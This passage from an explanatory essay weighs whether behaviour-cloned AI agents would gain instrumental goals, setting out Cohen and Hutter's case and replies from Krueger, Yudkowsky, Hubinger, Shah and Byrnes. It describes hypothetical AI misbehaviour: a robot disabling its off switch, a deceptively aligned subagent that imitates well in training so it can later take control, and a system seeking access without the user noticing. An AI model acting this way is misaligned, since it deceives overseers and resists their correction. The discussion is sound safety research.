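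3. It might therefore end up with a planning process that doesn't share human aims, and such a process would probably have instrumental goals.

His example is a person who plans over a limited period. The model might learn the planning without the time limit. "Dock as often as possible" is a simpler aim than "dock as often as possible this week", and the simpler aim gives our robot a reason to disable its switch.

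Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain all of its data. Even if a few of the recorded actions look like the work of a perfect planner, a model that plans like a human in most situations and perfectly in a few special ones would be more complicated than one that always plans like a human. And if perfect planning includes taking control of the world to be sure of achieving a goal, then no human has ever planned perfectly, even after hours of deliberation.

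The switch example shows how this works for an ideal predictor. Suppose the description of the unlimited planner is 20 bits shorter than that of the limited planner, which makes it about a million times more probable before any data. Suppose also that the unlimited planner would ignore a switch within reach on only one day in a thousand, while the limited planner would always ignore it. After two recorded days on which the operator ignored a switch within reach, the two explanations are about equally probable. After three, the limited planner is about 1,000 times more probable.

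This requires recordings in which the operator could have reached the switch. If the switch was always behind a locked door, both explanations fit the data and the simpler one keeps its advantage. This gap in the data is probably smaller for language models than for robots, because human writing describes many people who had chances to grab power and didn't take them, though far fewer of those people had the abilities a future system might have.

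Krueger answers this reply by picturing a neural network as less like an ideal predictor and more like a student who has a series of sudden insights. The network might first learn to plan, and only later learn the limits and rules of thumb that characterize human planning. In between, it would plan without them.

That period may not matter much on its own. A network trained only by cloning takes no actions in the world during training, so a temporary unlimited planner can't do anything unless its developers stop training too early. The period would matter more if the planner could somehow keep its goals through the rest of training. Krueger is quite unsure how serious the problem is, and he lists reasons it might not be serious, including that mistakes in imitating people may be fairly harmless.

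### Yudkowsky on means-end reasoning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued on Twitter in 2023 that anything able to simulate a person doing means-end reasoning must contain the ability to do means-end reasoning. Means-end reasoning is working out which actions will bring about a goal. Cohen and Hutter expand this into an argument with two premises:

1. An imitator that can simulate people doing means-end reasoning contains a part that can do it.
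2. That part will probably discover that the best way to reach its ends is to gain control over humans, so it will do so.

Their first reply is that "reasoning" covers two different things. People reason about means and ends fairly well but a bit lazily, and an imitator needs that kind of reasoning to predict them. Reasoning that uses every available resource would predict people badly.

Their second reply is that a planning component returns a plan when it is given a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what those actions do. If the network, while predicting a factory manager, works out which keystrokes would send the emails and payments needed to manufacture computers, no computers get made unless something sends those emails and payments. The component could carry out its own plans only if the available actions included writing to the computer's own memory, and predicting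 a person never requires the network to include that action in the list.

This second reply is less reassuring for a clone that acts. When a company connects a clone to an email account, the keystrokes it predicts are actually sent, and the plan is carried out. We then have to rely on the first reply, that the plan is the manager's ordinary one and not the best possible one.

Yudkowsky's original sentence supports only the first premise, which seems right. Karvonen's chess network, for example, seemed to play below its ability when it predicted weak players. But the second premise requires the component to have goals of its own, and the ability to plan doesn't give it any. The ability still matters, because later training could direct it toward a different goal.

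### Hubinger's subagent

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) described *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during training in order to act on other goals later. Cohen and Hutter adapt it to imitation:

1. One network that predicts people well would simply simulate the person and output what they would do.
2. Another would contain a *subagent*, a part with goals of its own that controls the output.
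3. The subagent believes that it runs on a computer on Earth, that poor imitation in training will change the network's weights, and that its outputs will affect the world after training.
4. It therefore imitates well during training, so that its weights, and with them its goals, stay as they are.
5. After training it acts on its goals, which could include taking control.
6. Both networks fit the recordings equally well, so the recordings can't rule out the second one.

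Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger and colleagues claim only that deceptive alignment might happen, and use examples of agents trained on reward. But Cohen and Hutter object mainly to the third step. They argue that a subagent could arise in a clone only because it helps with prediction. To help, it must know how its choices affect the prediction, but it doesn't need to believe that its choices have effects after the next weight update, and it has never seen such an effect in training.

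They admit that the network must know a lot about the world to predict people. But a model of how its own choices change the world is something different, and they think it is extra complexity that training gives no reason to add.

Their other objection is to the fourth step. The network must contain a part that works out what the person would do, or it couldn't imitate. During training, the subagent only has to approve that part's answer every time, which Cohen and Hutter observe a rock could do equally well. Training should therefore replace the subagent with something that always approves, or use its weights for something more useful. They compare this to a network that has learned to identify both the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If training continues with pictures alone, the network will gradually lose its ability to recognise artists.

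The subagent might fade slowly, though. If it always approves, its presence doesn't raise the loss, so the pressure against it comes mainly from other uses for its weights. A large network with spare capacity might keep it for a long time. Cohen and Hutter say this objection isn't conclusive and gets more complicated if the subagent and the imitating part share weights.

The objection about beliefs also looks weaker for models trained on today's internet. Some of that text was written by earlier language models, and some describes what those models did and how their companies retrained them. Training on this text gives a network some evidence that the outputs of networks like itself affect the world. The network could learn this without learning that its own next output will have effects, but it would be closer to learning that than a clone trained only on *Minecraft* videos.

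Cohen and Hutter also answer three arguments. The first is that a part of the network that directs its attention would seek control to predict better (Yudkowsky, 2008). The second is that a predictor would take seriously the idea that distant intelligent beings are supplying its data and might slip in harmful predictions (Paul Christiano, 2016). The third is that a text imitator would come to treat its own output as the story of an AI taking over the world and continue that story (gwern, 2022).

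### Goals borrowed from people

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, giving imitation as an example of how to build an agent that isn't goal-directed in the worrying sense. One objection is that predicting a goal-directed person takes similar reasoning. Shah replies that an imitator would be only as goal-directed as people are, and that people are only partly goal-directed.

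He also expects an agent that gets its goals from a person to have fewer instrumental goals than the person. Suppose his assistant pursues X because he does, and switches to Y when he does. Its aim is then something like "whatever Rohin wants", and it is uncertain what that is. If he reaches for its off switch, that is evidence that he wants it off, so it has less reason to resist than an agent that simply wants X. It would still copy his instrumental goals, such as saving money, but would not add its own.

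Suppose our robot finds a master key that no operator ever had. In Shah's picture, it takes the key if it is confident that the operator would, and otherwise tries to find out what the operator would do. But he doesn't claim that present methods would produce a robot that does this. A clone trained in the usual way would extrapolate in some way, and might take the key, leave it, or destroy it.

Shah's picture also depends on the assistant continuing to learn from the person. If developers clone someone who is pursuing X and then freeze the weights, the clone may keep pursuing X after the person has moved on to Y. Shah's reason for expecting fewer instrumental goals would then no longer apply, because the clone's goal would no longer follow the person's. A language model with frozen weights is an intermediate case, because it can read about the change in its prompt.

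We could test this by giving a clone a task that would be easier with administrator access, which people doing the same job had never requested. In half the episodes, the history would show the user becoming uncomfortable with how much access the system already has. A policy acting on the user's behalf should ask for less access in those episodes, while one with a goal of its own should ask just as often or try to get access without the user noticing.

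### Could pure imitation be useful enough?

If imitation is safe because it copies people, it may also be limited to what people can do. Many valuable uses of advanced AI, such as making scientific discoveries, would require going beyond that limit. If clones can't do so, developers will have a strong reason to add reward training, which would remove the protection that Cohen and Hutter describe.

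In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that pure imitation can't copy the way people learn. A person's brain changes as they work on a problem for months. A clone's weights are fixed once training ends, so it would have to reproduce the effect of those changes using only its temporary internal activity.

Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which a language model is trained from scratch on text that contains no linear algebra, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and asked difficult questions that the books don't answer. He predicts that it would fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrix multiplication, and the network has only a fixed number of layers in which to build one idea on another. Each time it writes a token, it has to make sense of the books again with the same weights. He thinks its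 own notes wouldn't help, because the network would have to make sense of them in the same way.

A commenter replied that notes could help, because a model might learn to write explanations that its early layers can interpret quickly, try several versions, and detect when one isn't working. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would need so many new concepts, since much of the knowledge is already in the training data. According to Byrnes, nobody has run the experiment. Current language models' achievements in mathematics don't settle the question, because those models learned linear algebra in pretraining and developers also trained them on reward.

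Another commenter argued that if Byrnes is right, the limit comes from fixed weights, so a reward-trained model with fixed weights would have it too. Both kinds of model would need some way to keep learning after release, and the safety question is then what the objective of that learning is. It could in principle be more imitation.

Byrnes thinks that won't work, and he explains why with an example from chess. Suppose we train AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns by playing against itself, to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. We then train a transformer on records of its progress from 0 to 2500, fix the transformer's weights, and have it try to continue improving to 3500. Byrnes is confident that it couldn't. A researcher who favours imitation replied that a good enough future imitator could, if it had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero. He thinks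 that imitating people faithfully over long periods would include imitating how they learn.

The chess clones that played better than their human demonstrators are weak evidence that imitation can produce new ideas, because they gained only by making fewer mistakes. But imitation could be useful without new ideas. Developers could run a clone of a good researcher for far longer than a person could work, or run many copies at once. Each copy would still reason like a person, so the protection should mostly remain, although the training recordings contain no examples of a thousand tireless copies of one person.

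Adding reward training is the more obvious way to give an imitation-trained agent new abilities. Byrnes gives the example of a *Pac-Man* player cloned from people who were all very nice to the ghosts. If its developers then train it to raise its score, it will quickly stop being nice.

Cohen and colleagues describe all current cutting-edge language models as reward-trained agents that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model, and they argue that this penalty can fail for very capable agents. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore applies to the pretrained models but not to the finished systems built from them.

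The distinction between imitation learners and long-term planning agents could still guide policy. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict the planning agents and treat imitation learners more lightly, so that rules for the safer systems don't delay rules for the dangerous ones. Whether this would work depends partly on how much developers would give up by relying on imitation.

Critics of imitation argue that a safe human imitation has to get people's values right, along with many quirks that don't matter for the task. A reward-trained planner can model people as roughly as its task allows, so they think it may reach dangerous abilities before a faithful imitation reaches useful ones. Defenders answer that an imitator only has to predict people in the situations they actually face, whereas a planner also has to predict the results of actions it will never take. They add that a planner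 would need a good model of human strategy before it could take control from people, so a dangerous planner may be about as hard to build as a useful imitation.
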